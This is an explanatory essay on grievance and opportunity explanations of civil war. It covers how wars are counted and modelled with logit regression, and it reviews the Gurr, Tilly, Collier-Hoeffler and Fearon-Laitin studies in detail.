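# Grievance and Opportunity as Explanations of Armed Rebellion

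## What the debate is about and how civil wars are counted

Grievance and opportunity are the two main explanations that social scientists give for armed rebellion. A grievance is a complaint about one's treatment or position that could move a person to rebel, whether or not it is well founded. Opportunity covers the conditions that make rebellion possible or easier, such as money, recruits, hiding places and a weak opponent. Researchers who stress grievance look for the causes of civil war in inequality, repression and exclusion from power, while those who stress opportunity look to poor and thinly policed states, mountains and sources of cash.

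Both camps try to explain why some countries have civil wars when most, including many whose people complain bitterly, do not. A civil war is a war between a state and an organised armed group inside it. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, the political scientists Fearon and Laitin (2003) counted roughly 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. They conservatively estimate that these wars killed 16.2 million people, about five times as many as wars between states did in the same years. The civil wars took place in 73 of the 161 countries in the data, so more than half had none. Poverty, discrimination and corrupt government are much more widespread than civil war.

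### Discontent and the means to act on it

The older answer is that people rebel when they are discontented enough. The American political scientist Ted Robert Gurr gave this view its best-known form in *Why Men Rebel* (1970), where he called the discontent "relative deprivation". In *Why Men Rebel Redux* (2011), he again defined it as the gap that people see between their "value expectations" and their "value capabilities". By value expectations he meant what people believe they have a right to, and by value capabilities what they think they can get and keep. Relative deprivation can therefore grow because living standards fall or because hopes rise. A comfortable person can feel it strongly even when a very poor person who expects nothing does not. Gurr gave the example of protesters against globalisation, who were mainly young people in rich countries that gain from it.

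He did not think that anger was enough. His model also included people's beliefs about whether violence was justified and useful, and the balance of organisation and force between dissidents and the government. The sociologist Tilly (1978), in *From Mobilization to Revolution*, quoted a compact version:

political violence = RD + (RD × JUST × BALANCE) + error

Here RD is relative deprivation, JUST is the belief in violence and BALANCE is the balance of strength. RD appears in both terms, and BALANCE multiplies its effect. If RD is zero, the formula yields no violence beyond the error term, however weak the government. If RD is large, the formula yields some violence even where the dissidents have no organisation.

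Tilly divided the analysis of collective action, meaning people acting together for common ends, into interests, organisation, mobilisation, opportunity and the action itself. Interests are what a group stands to gain or lose from its dealings with other groups. Mobilisation is the process of gaining joint control of the resources the group needs, such as labour, goods, weapons or votes. Opportunity concerns the group's relation to the world around it, including the chance that the government will crush it. A group with strong interests may still do nothing if it lacks the rest. Tilly's example came from Marx's account of the French revolution of 1848. Many parts of the population had intense grievances, but those who brought down the regime could also communicate among themselves and saw that they had interests in common. The peasants were miserable but had no such ties, and they did not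 join in.

Tilly also criticized the evidence. Gurr had tested his theory on 1,100 "strife events" in 114 states and colonies from 1961 to 1965, but he had not measured relative deprivation or the belief in violence directly. Instead he used conditions that presumably produced deprivation and behaviour that presumably reflected the belief in violence. The results gave particular support to a cluster of variables from outside the core of the theory. A later version of the model contained much less psychology, and Tilly thought that whatever central argument remained was about the actors' interests and their capacity to act.

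Gurr later conceded much of this. He wrote that research had mostly confirmed that the way people are organised is the immediate source of political action, and he thought it had been a mistake to suggest that people who react violently to injustice are non-rational. But he complained that Tilly never worked out how a group's grievances and beliefs shape its mobilisation.

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that rebels have grievances and that grievances alone do not produce a rebellion. The disagreement is about which of the two varies from place to place and over time, grievance or the means of fighting. If nearly every country contains enough angry people to staff a rebellion, differences in anger cannot explain which countries go to war, but differences in the means of fighting might. If serious grievance is concentrated in certain places and periods, it could explain much of the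 difference. Settling this means comparing many countries over many years, which requires a list of civil wars.

### What goes on the list

Tilly held that a state loses undivided control when people who used to obey the government start to obey a rival body that claims to govern, paying it taxes and giving it soldiers even though the government forbids it. Obedience is hard to observe from a distance, so researchers who compare many countries mostly count deaths instead.

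Fearon and Laitin count a conflict as a civil war if it involves fighting between a state (or claimants to it) and an organised group that wants to take over the government, win power in a region or change policy by force. It must kill at least 1,000 people in total and an average of at least 100 a year, with at least 100 dead on each side. The last condition excludes massacres, in which the victims put up no organised resistance. A war starts in the first year with 100 deaths, or with an earlier violent event that led to the later violence. It ends with a victory, a general demobilisation, or a truce or agreement that brings two years of peace.

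These rules are reasonable, but other researchers have reasonably chosen different ones. In *What Is Civil War?*, Sambanis (2004) compared nine lists of civil wars from 1960 to 1993 and found that the number of war starts ranged from 58 to 116. He traced much of this variation to a few decisions.

Definitions of civil war differ on whether the 1,000 deaths must occur within a single year or may add up over time. If a conflict kills 600 people, stops for three years and then kills 600 more, a cumulative rule may count it as one civil war, while an annual rule would not count it at all. An annual rule can also count one long war as several if its yearly death toll repeatedly rises above and falls below the threshold. Fearon and Laitin's criteria include a yearly average but still produce odd results, since a conflict with 900 deaths in nine years is not a war and one with 1,000 deaths in ten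 years is.

Another decision is whether to adjust the death threshold for population. Five hundred deaths in a country of half a million people is the same share of the population as 20,000 deaths in a country of 20 million, which every list would include. Most lists leave out the Dhofar rebellion in Oman (1965–1976), an organised insurgency with a political programme, because too few people died in it. Sambanis suspects that the counting rule partly explains why population size predicts civil war so dependably, since a large country reaches a fixed number of deaths more easily.

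Colonial wars are a third source of difference. Fearon and Laitin include 13 of them and assign each to the empire that fought it, so the Algerian war of independence counts as a French civil war. They argue that dropping these cases would be like removing the war in Chechnya from Russia's record if the Chechens won independence. Sambanis prefers to keep colonial wars separate because, he argues, an average income or democracy score for a whole empire describes neither the citizens at home nor the subjects in the colonies. Fearon and Laitin ran their analysis both with and without the colonial wars.

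Researchers also disagree about how to classify conflicts in which a war gradually turns into one-sided killing. For Argentina in the 1970s, Fearon and Laitin record a civil war from 1973 to 1977, another researcher records a mass political killing by the state from 1976 to 1980, and one version of the widely used Correlates of War list includes no civil war.

Sambanis's own rules give 145 civil war starts between 1945 and 1999, of which he marks 20 as ambiguous. Wars start in 2.08% of country-years on his list, which is close to Fearon and Laitin's rate, but lists with similar totals can include different wars. The lists differ more on when wars began and ended than on whether they happened, and some but not all statistical findings change with the list used.

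### Onsets, country-years and the base rate

Most of the research discussed here concerns civil war onset, which means the start of a war, as distinct from its length or severity. The causes of onset may differ from the causes of long wars, so the number of ongoing wars can be a misleading guide to why wars start. Fearon and Laitin found that after 1945 about 2.31 wars broke out each year, with no trend up or down, while only about 1.85 ended. Unfinished wars therefore accumulated until 25 were under way in 1999, and the average age of the wars in progress rose from two years in 1947 to about 15. The large number of wars in the 1990s was due in large part to wars from earlier decades that had not ended.

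To study onset, researchers usually divide the data into country-years, each covering one country in one calendar year. A country-year is coded 1 if a civil war began in it and 0 otherwise. Researchers differ on how to treat years in which an earlier war continues. Fearon and Laitin keep them as zeros, because 14 of their wars started while another was in progress in the same country. The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, whose work is central to the case for opportunity, drop them. They also use five-year episodes instead of single years, so a war that starts in 1961 and one that starts in 1964 fall into the same period.

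Fearon and Laitin's data contain 127 civil war starts in 6,610 country-years, a base rate of 1.92 per 100 before accounting for differences between countries. If the chance of a war starting is 0.0192 each year, the chance of none starting is 0.9808 each year and 0.9808 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, over ten years. The risk over a decade is therefore about 18%. The same calculation gives about 9% over five years, so a percentage from a study of five-year episodes cannot be compared with one from a study of country-years without conversion.

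The calculation assumes the same risk in every country and year, but the rate fell from 4.6 onsets per 100 country-years in the late 1940s to 2.0 in the 1990s, and it was about three in Asia compared with about two in Africa and Latin America. Still, 18% is a useful baseline for judging any claim that a country is "at risk". Because onsets are rare, a forecaster who predicted peace for every country in every year would be right about 98% of the time without explaining anything, so the share of correct predictions is a poor test of a theory of war.

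### Odds ratios

The standard tool for such data is logit regression, a method for estimating how several factors at once are related to the probability of a yes-or-no event. It works with odds. If *p* is the probability of an onset, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The model sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a weighted sum of the country's characteristics:

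ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a characteristic, such as income or population, and each *b* is a coefficient that the method estimates from the data. When *x*₁ rises by one unit and the other characteristics stay the same, the odds are multiplied by *e* to the power *b*₁, which is called the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, 2 means doubled odds, and 0.5 means halved odds.

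Doubling the odds of civil war onset raises the annual risk less than it may seem to. At the base rate of 1.92 onsets per 100 country-years, the odds are 0.0192 / 0.9808, or 0.0196. Doubling them to 0.0392 gives a probability of 0.0377, or about 3.8 onsets per 100 country-years. Over ten years, though, the same doubling raises the risk from about 18% to about 32%, which a government would notice. Doubling the odds of a rare event nearly doubles its probability, but doubling the odds of an event that happens half the time raises its probability only to two thirds.

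Fearon and Laitin estimate a coefficient of 1.658 for states in their first two years of independence. Raising *e* to that power gives an odds ratio of 5.25, so the odds of civil war onset are about five times as high in those years as in others. The coefficient's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, is 0.342, which puts the usual 95% range for the odds ratio at roughly 2.7 to 10. The range is wide because there are so few wars to estimate from.

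### Why motives need proxies

A regression can only use what somebody has measured for every country and every year, and nobody surveyed the resentments of 161 populations from 1945 onwards. Fearon and Laitin also point out that grievances are hard to measure independently of the rebellions they are supposed to explain. If a researcher infers grievance from the fact that people took up arms, and then uses that grievance to explain the fighting, the reasoning is circular.

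Grievance cannot be measured directly, so researchers use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it. Fearon and Laitin used scores for democracy and civil liberties, an index of income inequality, and indicators of whether the state favoured one religion or denied official recognition to a language spoken by at least 5% of the people. The democracy and civil liberties scores were included because people with a vote and legal rights should on average have less to resent. Such measures are crude. The inequality figures covered only 108 countries and were of poor quality, and a national average may not reflect how a government treats a particular region or ethnic group. A proxy can also be circular if it partly measures the conflict it is meant to explain. The civil liberties score takes freedom from war and insurgency into account, so Fearon and Laitin used scores from before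 the year in question.

Opportunity also has to be measured by proxies, and they are not obviously better than those for grievance. Fearon and Laitin measured rough terrain by the share of a country that is mountainous, which misses swamp and jungle. Foreign help for rebels is fairly easy to record once a war has begun, but onset depends on whether help would have been available beforehand, which can rarely be observed. Tilly noted in 1978 that it is hard to reconstruct the chances a group realistically had, and too easy to second-guess them once the outcome is known.

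When a proxy for grievance shows no association with war, grievance may be irrelevant, or the proxy may be a poor measure of it. Even if there is an association, it can be unclear what the proxy measures. Income per head is the most contested case. Fearon and Laitin treat it mainly as a sign of how well a state can police and administer its territory. But low income may also mean that young men have little to lose by joining a rebel band, and poverty can be a grievance in its own right.

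## The hypothesis that rebellion happens wherever it is feasible

The best-known case for opportunity went through three versions in nine years. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*, a World Bank working paper of 2000, described rebels who fight for loot. In the journal article that grew out of it, *Greed and grievance in civil war*, Collier and Hoeffler (2004) allowed rebels any motive but argued that the chance to build a rebel army is rare. Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009), in *Beyond greed and grievance*, proposed the feasibility hypothesis, that rebellion will occur wherever it is financially and militarily possible.

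The two later versions draw on what the economist Jack Hirshleifer called the Machiavelli Theorem, which says that nobody passes up a profitable opportunity to exploit someone else. If that is true, greed is as common in peaceful countries as in warring ones, so differences in opportunity must explain why only some countries have wars. The theorem is an assumption here, not a proven result, and it is a strong one because, taken literally, it implies that in a peaceful country nobody could have profited from violence.

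### Rebellion as organised crime

In the 2000 version, Collier and Hoeffler compared a rebel group to an army without tax revenue. The group must persuade people to risk death over a long period, and must feed and pay them. Rebel groups usually have between 500 and 5,000 members, far more than a criminal gang can support by extorting shopkeepers. Exports of primary commodities, meaning crops and raw materials, can support a larger force. Producers cannot move their mines, land or trees when rebels demand a share, and they must send their produce to a port along routes that rebels can attack.

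They turned this into a small model. Let *T* be the tribute that rebels could extract from exports if no soldiers stood in their way, *r* the number of rebels and *g* the number of government soldiers. Then

rebel revenue = *T* × *r* / (*r* + *g*)

The rebels also need a minimum force to survive, because the army will hunt down a group that is too small. The model sets this minimum at a fraction *β* of the government's force. Each rebel costs a wage *w*, which rises with the country's average income. A rebellion starts if the smallest force that can survive is able to pay for itself, and this condition simplifies to

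*T* ≥ (1 + *β*) × *w* × *g*

Suppose that *β* is one half and the government has 10,000 soldiers. The rebels then need 5,000 fighters and capture a third of the tribute. That third covers 5,000 wages only if the whole tribute is worth at least 15,000 wages.

In the model, higher average income makes rebellion less likely, because rebel wages rise and a richer government can afford more soldiers, while the tribute grows more slowly. The tribute rises steeply when commodity exports are a small share of the economy and then flattens out, but government revenue from exports keeps rising in proportion. The risk of rebellion should therefore rise with dependence on commodity exports at first and then fall. All three papers report this pattern, with risk peaking when these exports make up between 25% and 33% of national income, but other researchers dispute this pattern.

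In this model, grievance is something that rebel leaders produce. Collier and Hoeffler gave the example of the Eritrean People's Liberation Front, which regularly withdrew troops from the front for six months of ideological training. If leaders can create resentment, objective conditions such as inequality or repression should not predict where wars start.

Their rival model contained only grievances: ethnic and religious hatred, political exclusion, and the wish to avenge an earlier war. They thought such rebellions would be rare because relief from injustice is a public good. Everyone in the group benefits if the rebels win, including those who stay at home, so each person has a reason to let others do the fighting and paying.

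The greed model predicted that diverse societies would be safer because it is hard to build a cohesive force from many groups, while the grievance model predicted that they would be more dangerous because there is more room for hatred. The 2000 study measured diversity by social fractionalisation, which combines the chance that two randomly chosen people speak different languages with the chance that they have different religions. In data for 161 countries from 1960 to 1999, with 43 war starts in the main regressions, diverse societies were safer. Collier and Hoeffler counted this as support for the greed model.

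### From greed to opportunity

By 2004 Collier and Hoeffler had dropped the model of rebellion as crime. They compared explaining rebellion to a murder investigation, in which a suspect needs both a motive and an opportunity. In their view, political scientists had treated motive as the rare element, while economists had treated opportunity as rare. They set out to compare the two explanations using proxies for each.

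Their list contains 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999. Each had to cause at least 1,000 combat deaths a year, with at least 5% of them on each side. They measured the explanatory variables at the start of each five-year episode or during the five years before it, so that the war itself could not have affected them, though an earlier war could have.

The main regressions contain only 46 of the 79 wars, because the others lack data on schooling or some other variable. The missing cases include the wars in Bosnia, Georgia, Azerbaijan and Tajikistan, and the Afghan war that began in 1978. These gaps are unlikely to be random. Collier and colleagues themselves remarked in 2009 that wars tend to occur where data collection has already broken down.

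The proxies for opportunity cover money for rebels, cheap recruits, cheap weapons and military advantage. The cost of recruits depends on forgone earnings, the income a person gives up by becoming a rebel. Collier and Hoeffler expected other social scientists to find this fanciful, so they pointed to the Russian civil war, in which the Red and White armies had four million desertions. The desertion rate was ten times higher in summer than in winter because the recruits were peasants with a harvest to bring in.

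The grievance proxies cover hatred between groups, repression, exclusion and economic inequality. The proxy for exclusion is "ethnic dominance", which means that the largest ethnic group makes up between 45% and 90% of the population. A group of that size can control politics, and the minority is still large enough to be worth exploiting.

| Proxy | Intended to capture | Peaceful episodes | Episodes with a war start |
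|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head (US$) | Forgone earnings | 4,219 | 1,645 |
| Male secondary enrolment (%) | Forgone earnings | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Growth over the previous five years (% a year) | Forgone earnings | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Months since the last civil war | Cost of weapons and organisation | 334 | 221 |
| Mountainous land (%) | Military advantage | 15.2 | 24.9 |
| Democracy score (0–10) | Repression | 4.1 | 1.8 |
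| Ethnic fractionalisation (0–100) | Hatred between groups | 38.6 | 52.6 |
| Ethnic dominance (% of episodes) | Exclusion | 46.5 | 45.2 |
| Income inequality (Gini index, 0–1) | Economic inequality | 0.406 | 0.410 |

Most of the opportunity proxies differ in the expected direction, as do two of the grievance proxies. The countries where wars broke out were on average much less democratic and more ethnically divided than those where none did. Income inequality was almost the same in both groups.

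### Which model fits better

Collier and Hoeffler first estimated the two models separately. They compared them using the pseudo R², which measures how much better a model fits the data than one that assigns the same risk to every episode, with 0 meaning no improvement. The opportunity model scored about 0.24 and the main grievance model 0.13, but the grievance model covered more episodes and more wars (59 instead of 46), so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The grievance model also included population size, geography and the time since the last war, so the grievance proxies do not account for all of its 0.13.

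Collier and Hoeffler also ran two formal tests, which summaries of the paper often leave out. The J-test compares models when neither is a special case of the other. The researcher estimates both models, then adds one model's predicted risk for each episode to the other model as an extra variable. If the grievance model's predictions improve the opportunity model, the opportunity model is incomplete.

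Each model's predictions improved the other, so the test gave no ground for rejecting either model in favour of its rival. The evidence was much stronger for the opportunity predictions, though. Their coefficient in the grievance model was about five times its standard error, while the coefficient on the grievance predictions in the opportunity model was less than twice its standard error, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

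For the second test, they combined both sets of variables in one model and used a likelihood-ratio test to check how much the fit worsened when they removed either set. Removing the opportunity variables worsened the fit by much more than chance alone would be likely to produce (the p-value is printed as 0.000). Removing the five grievance proxies worsened it by an amount small enough to be chance (p = 0.165). The test therefore rejected the grievance model as a sufficient account but did not reject the opportunity model.

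In the 2000 working paper, the same kind of test rejected both the greed model and the grievance model. The greed model alone fit significantly worse than the combined model (p = 0.042). Both the data and the test changed between 2000 and 2004. The 2000 test covered two grievance proxies, democracy and ethnic dominance, while the 2004 test covered five at once, of which only ethnic dominance was significant on its own. Testing a variable that matters together with several weak ones can hide its effect. The results suggest that opportunity proxies predict war starts much better than grievance proxies do, and that ethnic dominance may add some predictive power.

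Collier and Hoeffler then removed insignificant variables one at a time until they reached a baseline model, in which ethnic dominance was the only remaining grievance proxy. Democracy, which had been highly significant in the grievance model, lost its significance once they controlled for income-related variables.

In the baseline model, a country with average values on every variable has a risk of 11.5% that a civil war will start within five years, or about 2.4% a year. This is higher than the share of episodes in which a war actually started, 46 of 688 or 6.7%. One reason is that the "average" country has 30.5 million people, a mean that a few very large countries pull up, and risk in the model rises with population. The other estimates start from the 11.5% and change one characteristic at a time:

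- Male secondary enrolment ten percentage points above average lowers the risk to 8.6%.
- One more percentage point of annual growth lowers it to 10.4%.
- Ethnic dominance nearly doubles the risk, from 8.8% without it to 15.9% with it.
- Immediately after a civil war the risk of another is about 32%, and it falls by roughly one percentage point a year.

The effect of ethnic dominance is larger than that of a ten-point rise in schooling, so the study did find some role for grievance. But the result is fragile. In the working paper, Collier and Hoeffler reported trying several ranges for the largest group's share of the population and finding the strongest effect at 45–90%. When they entered the share directly, it had no significant effect. Choosing the range that fits the data best tends to exaggerate its importance.

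### Motives that the data cannot separate

Collier and Hoeffler admitted that their data could not settle the contest between greed and grievance suggested by the title of their 2004 article. They distinguished three kinds of rebel: those who fight for profit, those who fight over grievances that they exaggerate or imagine, and those whose grievances rest on objective facts such as unusually severe repression. They called greed and misperceived grievance "observationally equivalent", meaning that both would produce the same data.

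Suppose that some people in every country would rebel for money, and others would rebel over an imagined wrong. Wars would then start wherever an armed group could survive, whatever its motive. A regression on country characteristics would pick out the same conditions in both cases, so it could not show what the rebels wanted. The study can therefore provide evidence against only the third kind of explanation, in which war starts because objective conditions are unusually bad. Collier and Hoeffler drew this conclusion too, writing that their evidence does not imply that rebels are necessarily criminals.

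Even that narrower conclusion depends on classifying each proxy correctly as a measure of grievance or opportunity, and several could be either. Low income, poor schooling and slow growth can all be grievances, and they can also make recruits cheap. Collier and Hoeffler replied that if people were rebelling against poverty, inequality should matter too, and it did not. The reply has some force, but people can resent being poor without comparing themselves to the rich, and the inequality data were of low quality.

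The time since the last war is ambiguous in the same way. The risk of a new war might fall because hatred fades or because weapons rust and rebel organisations dissolve. Collier and Hoeffler tested this using the number of a country's emigrants living in the United States. After five years of peace, a country with the largest such diaspora had about six times the risk of renewed war as a country with the smallest. Emigrants may keep their own hatreds alive, but they are unlikely to have much influence on the feelings of millions of people at home. Their money, however, can replace lost weapons and organisation. Wars also cause emigration, so a large diaspora might be a sign of a terrible war. To allow for this, Collier and Hoeffler replaced the actual post-war numbers with estimates that removed the effect of the war. The result held, though it depends on only 29 wars.

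### The feasibility hypothesis

In 2009 Collier and colleagues made the argument more general. They reasoned that nearly every state has an army, so a civil war is distinguished by the existence of a second one. In most countries, creating a rebel army would be prohibitively expensive and extremely dangerous, whatever its aims, but where it is possible, they argued, someone will do it. They described the conditions that make it possible as a niche and the rebel leader as a "social entrepreneur" who is the first to fill it. The leader may have a political programme, a religious one or none, and on this view the programme is incidental to why the war happened.

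They stated a testable version as Hypothesis 1, which holds that factors that matter for the financial and military feasibility of rebellion, but not for motivation, "decisively increase the risk of civil war". Income cannot test the hypothesis because it affects both feasibility and motivation. A suitable variable has to make rebellion easier or harder without changing people's reasons for rebelling.

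Collier and colleagues used the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in the northeast of Sri Lanka, to show how high the financial barrier to rebellion is. One estimate put the Tigers' spending at between $200 million and $350 million a year, or 20% to 34% of the output of the region they claimed. The British Conservative Party, which was then in opposition and unusually well funded, spent about $50 million a year, or 0.002% of Britain's output. Collier and colleagues calculated that the Tigers spent at least 10,000 times as much relative to the size of the economy.

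The Tigers spent only four to seven times as much as the party in dollars. The much larger ratio comes from dividing the Tigers' budget by the output of a small, poor region and the party's by the output of a large, rich country. That ratio still shows that the local population could hardly have paid for the war by itself, and the 2004 article mentions money that the Tigers received from Tamils in North America. But the estimate dates from 2006, more than twenty years after the war began, and a group that is just starting may need much less money than a mature rebel army.

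The new regressions cover 1965 to 2004 and include 71 wars in 1,063 episodes, up from 46 wars in 688 episodes. The estimated risk of war for a country with average characteristics is now 4.6%. Collier and colleagues stressed that their core economic results had survived, and low income, slow growth and commodity exports are indeed still associated with more war, but several other findings changed.

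| Finding | 2000 | 2004 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social fractionalisation | Lowers risk | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Ethnic dominance | Doubles risk | Nearly doubles risk | No significant effect |
| Population | Risk almost proportional to it | Risk roughly proportional to it | Doubling it raises risk by a fifth |
| Share of young men | Not significant | Not significant | Weak positive effect (p = 0.12) |

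The first row matters most for the theory. In 2000, diversity was the variable on which the greed and grievance models disagreed, and its protective effect supported the greed model. With better data the effect reversed, and doubling social fractionalisation from 18% to 36% raised the risk from 4.6% to about 6.7%. By the working paper's standard, this supports the grievance model. Collier and colleagues no longer predicted a direction for this variable and did not discuss what the reversal meant for the earlier argument.

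Another problem is that the effect of population cannot be used to test the theory, because its proponents have plausibly read different results as support for it. In 2004, Collier and Hoeffler suggested that a risk proportional to population was more likely if opportunities caused wars, although they granted that it was compatible with grievance. In 2009, Collier and colleagues found that the risk rose much less than proportionally and took this as a sign that large states provide security more efficiently, which also fits feasibility.

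### Do the new variables measure feasibility alone?

Collier and colleagues based their argument on three new variables: French military protection in Africa, the share of young men in the population, and the share of mountainous land. They called all three significant in their introduction but only two in their conclusion. In the core regression, only French protection is significant at the usual 5% level, and only narrowly. The p-values for young men and mountains are 0.12 and 0.14. Some alternative regressions gave stronger results for young men, including one that covered all 84 wars on their list by filling in missing data statistically.

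French protection is the best test of feasibility among the three. After independence, France kept military bases across its former African colonies and in effect guaranteed their governments' security. Collier and colleagues coded 16 countries as protected from 1965 to 1999. They estimated the risk of civil war in these countries at 2.6% per five-year period, compared with 8.2% for countries with the same characteristics but no protection.

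The low risk might instead come from something else that France left behind, such as its style of administration. To check this, they added one variable for all former French colonies and another for sub-Saharan Africa. With these and the variable for French protection in Africa all in the regression, none was significant. When they removed the weakest, French protection in Africa became significant again. This favours the security explanation only modestly, because the data could not separate the effects of the three variables when all were included.

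The number of cases is also small. The averages in the paper imply about four war starts in 107 protected episodes, whereas a risk of 8.2% would have produced about nine. Two or three more wars would have removed much of the difference. One later case, Côte d'Ivoire, fits the hypothesis. France let a coup there stand at the end of the 1990s, which Collier and colleagues treat as the end of the guarantee, and a civil war began in 2002.

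They could think of no way French protection would have reduced people's motives for rebelling. They also noted that France had supported "tainted regimes", and protecting a bad government should, if anything, add to grievances. This makes the French case the strongest evidence for Hypothesis 1. Other explanations remain possible, because a foreign patron may also bring aid, trade or pressure on the government, and the regression does not measure these.

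The other two variables are easier to question. Rebel groups recruit young men, so a larger share of them in the population makes recruitment easier. But Collier and colleagues acknowledged that young men may also be alienated or exploited by older generations, in which case their share also reflects grievance. Mountains give rebels places to hide, but people in mountain regions may also be unusually poor and resent the richer plains.

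The size of the reported effect of young men also needs careful interpretation. According to the paper, doubling the share of males aged 15 to 29 in the population raises the risk of war from 4.6% to 19.7%. That share averages 12.9%, so doubling it would make them about a quarter of the population and more than half of all males. Hardly any society has a share that high. The share averaged 12.9% in peaceful episodes and 13.3% in episodes when a war started.

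This affects Collier and colleagues' most striking comparison, between two hypothetical countries that are average except on the three new variables. The first has French protection, half the average share of young men and no mountains. The second has no protection and twice the average share of young men, and is as mountainous as Nepal. Their estimated risks are 0.6% and 32.9%. If both had the average share of young men, the paper's coefficients would give risks of about 1.3% and 9%. That gap is still large, but much of it comes from mountains, whose effect is uncertain.

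They then sharpened the contrast by adding population size and commodity exports. The safe territory became a single country of 50 million people without such exports, and the dangerous one became five countries of 10 million each that depend on them. They estimated the risk of a war starting at 0.3% in the safe territory and 99.8% somewhere in the dangerous one, and concluded that where rebellion is feasible, it will occur.

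The 99.8% appears to be an arithmetic mistake. A footnote gives the risk in each small country as 28.5%. The chance that all five stay at peace is 0.715 to the fifth power, or about 19%, so the chance of at least one war is about 81%. Raising 0.285 to the fifth power and subtracting the result from 1 gives the printed figure, but that is the chance that at least one of the five stays at peace. With an average share of young men, the chance of at least one war falls to about 31%.

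Under the paper's own assumptions, a country where the three new variables make rebellion as easy as possible has a 32.9% chance of war in five years, so about two in three such periods would pass peacefully. The results support the claim that some conditions make rebellion more likely without giving anyone a new reason to rebel, but they do not show that rebellion will occur wherever it is feasible. A defender could reply that the peaceful countries lacked some unmeasured condition, but that would make the hypothesis impossible to refute.

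Collier and colleagues said their evidence was "not decisive" and called for detailed local studies of how rebel groups form. They were bolder about policy, arguing that if feasibility determines where wars start, governments that want fewer civil wars should make rebellion harder. Separately, they argued that governments should remedy justified grievances because they are justified, whether or not doing so prevents a war.

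## Weak states and rough terrain

Collier and Hoeffler began with the rebels' costs and income, while Fearon and Laitin's version of the opportunity argument began with the government the rebels face. Fearon and Laitin agreed that rebels need money, but argued that poor countries have more civil wars mainly because poor states cannot police their own territory. They called this view "more Hobbesian than economic", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a strong ruler live in fear of one another. Where the state is weak and unpredictable, local strongmen can offer rough justice and collect taxes for themselves or for a larger cause.

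### How a small armed group survives

Insurgency is war by small, lightly armed bands operating from rural bases. Fearon and Laitin describe it as a technology because people with very different aims can use it. Communists fought this way in Southeast Asia, Islamists in Afghanistan and Algeria, and right-wing rebels in Nicaragua. Of the non-colonial wars on their list, Fearon and Laitin classed 58 as ethnic, 20 as mixed and 36 as not ethnic. They think nearly all of these wars were insurgencies.

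Rebels start out much weaker than the government. Even a poorly equipped army could kill or capture them fairly easily if it knew who they were and where to find them, so a new rebel group has to hide. Rough terrain with few roads, far from the capital, makes the group harder to find. A friendly country across the border can shelter it.

Rebels also depend on villagers to stay hidden, because villagers often know who they are and a single informer can do a small band great harm. Fearon and Laitin disagree with the many scholars who assume that villagers keep quiet because they share the rebels' cause. They argue that sympathy helps but that rebels can manage without it if they have local knowledge, meaning information about who is doing what in each village. A band that will find out who talked to the soldiers can credibly threaten to punish them. Rebels who claim to fight for an ethnic group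 often use such threats against its own members, so an ethnic insurgency does not show that the group as a whole wants to fight. Insurgents prefer the countryside because an informer in a city can go to the police without anyone noticing.

A government fighting an insurgency has to identify the rebels without ruining the lives of the civilians around them. The United States failed at this in Vietnam, as did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, although both had far more money than most governments that face insurgents. Fearon and Laitin think the problem is almost insoluble for a poor state. Some governments cannot control their field commanders, and others let soldiers loot instead of paying them properly. The resulting abuses tend to drive local people towards the rebels.

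A rebel group that can hide does not need to be large. Fearon and Laitin estimate that 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas can keep a long and destructive war going. In a country of 10 million, 2,000 is one person in 5,000. They conclude that the average level of discontent may matter little, since almost every country contains that many people who are angry enough to fight. They therefore expected that, among states of similar strength, democracy and equal treatment of minorities would do little to prevent civil war.

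The conclusion rests on an unmeasured assumption about how many very angry people there are. Suppose that discontent follows a bell curve and that only the angriest person in 5,000 would take up arms. If average discontent rose by half a standard deviation, about six times as many people would pass the same threshold. Average discontent would therefore matter a great deal in countries where recruits are scarce, unless every country already had more potential rebels than a war requires.

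State weakness can also give people a reason to rebel. A government whose soldiers rob villagers is easier to fight, and villagers are more likely to resent it. Fearon and Laitin argue that brutal and indiscriminate retaliation helps rebels recruit, so their theory of opportunity includes a grievance that the war produces. They distinguish this from broad grievances that exist before a war, such as a lack of political rights.

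### What the 2003 regressions found

In Fearon and Laitin's logit regressions, lower income per head was strongly associated with civil war onset. Each $1,000 less in annual income per head, in 1985 dollars, was associated with 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year (the coefficient is −0.344 per $1,000). The table gives their estimated risks over ten years for countries at the median on everything except the characteristic shown.

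| Characteristic | Value | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $573 (10th percentile) | 18% |
| Income per head | $1,995 (median) | 11% |
| Income per head | $9,505 (90th percentile) | 1% |
| Mountainous land | None (10th percentile) | 6.5% |
| Mountainous land | About half the country (90th percentile) | 13.2% |
| Population | 1.4 million (10th percentile) | 6.4% |
| Population | 56.3 million (90th percentile) | 16.4% |

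The income result also holds among the mostly former colonies of Africa, the Middle East and Asia, where $1,000 less income goes with 34% higher odds of civil war, so it does not come only from the contrast between the West and everywhere else. Fearon and Laitin attribute the effect of population partly to the extra layers of officials that a large country needs to know what is happening in its villages, and partly to its larger pool of potential rebel recruits.

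The odds of civil war onset are five times as high in newly independent states as in older ones. An otherwise median country has an 11% chance of civil war in its first two years of independence, about the same as an older state has over ten years. Fearon and Laitin argue that this is because a new state suddenly loses the support of the imperial army and has to rely on untested forces.

They measured political instability with Polity, a dataset that scores governments from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. Countries whose score had shifted by three or more points in any of the previous three years had 67% higher odds of war onset. Shifts in either direction raised the risk of war in the following year, but shifts away from democracy were much more strongly linked to it.

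Mixed regimes, which score between −5 and 5 on the Polity scale, had about 68% higher odds of civil war onset than full autocracies, although problems in how Polity codes countries already in turmoil weaken this result. Earlier researchers had suggested that autocracies avoid war by crushing dissent, whatever their people's grievances. Fearon and Laitin objected that this does not explain why rulers keep a mixed regime despite the higher risk. They suspect that such rulers often lack the resources for a successful autocracy or are too divided to act against a new rebel group, but they did not measure either weakness directly.

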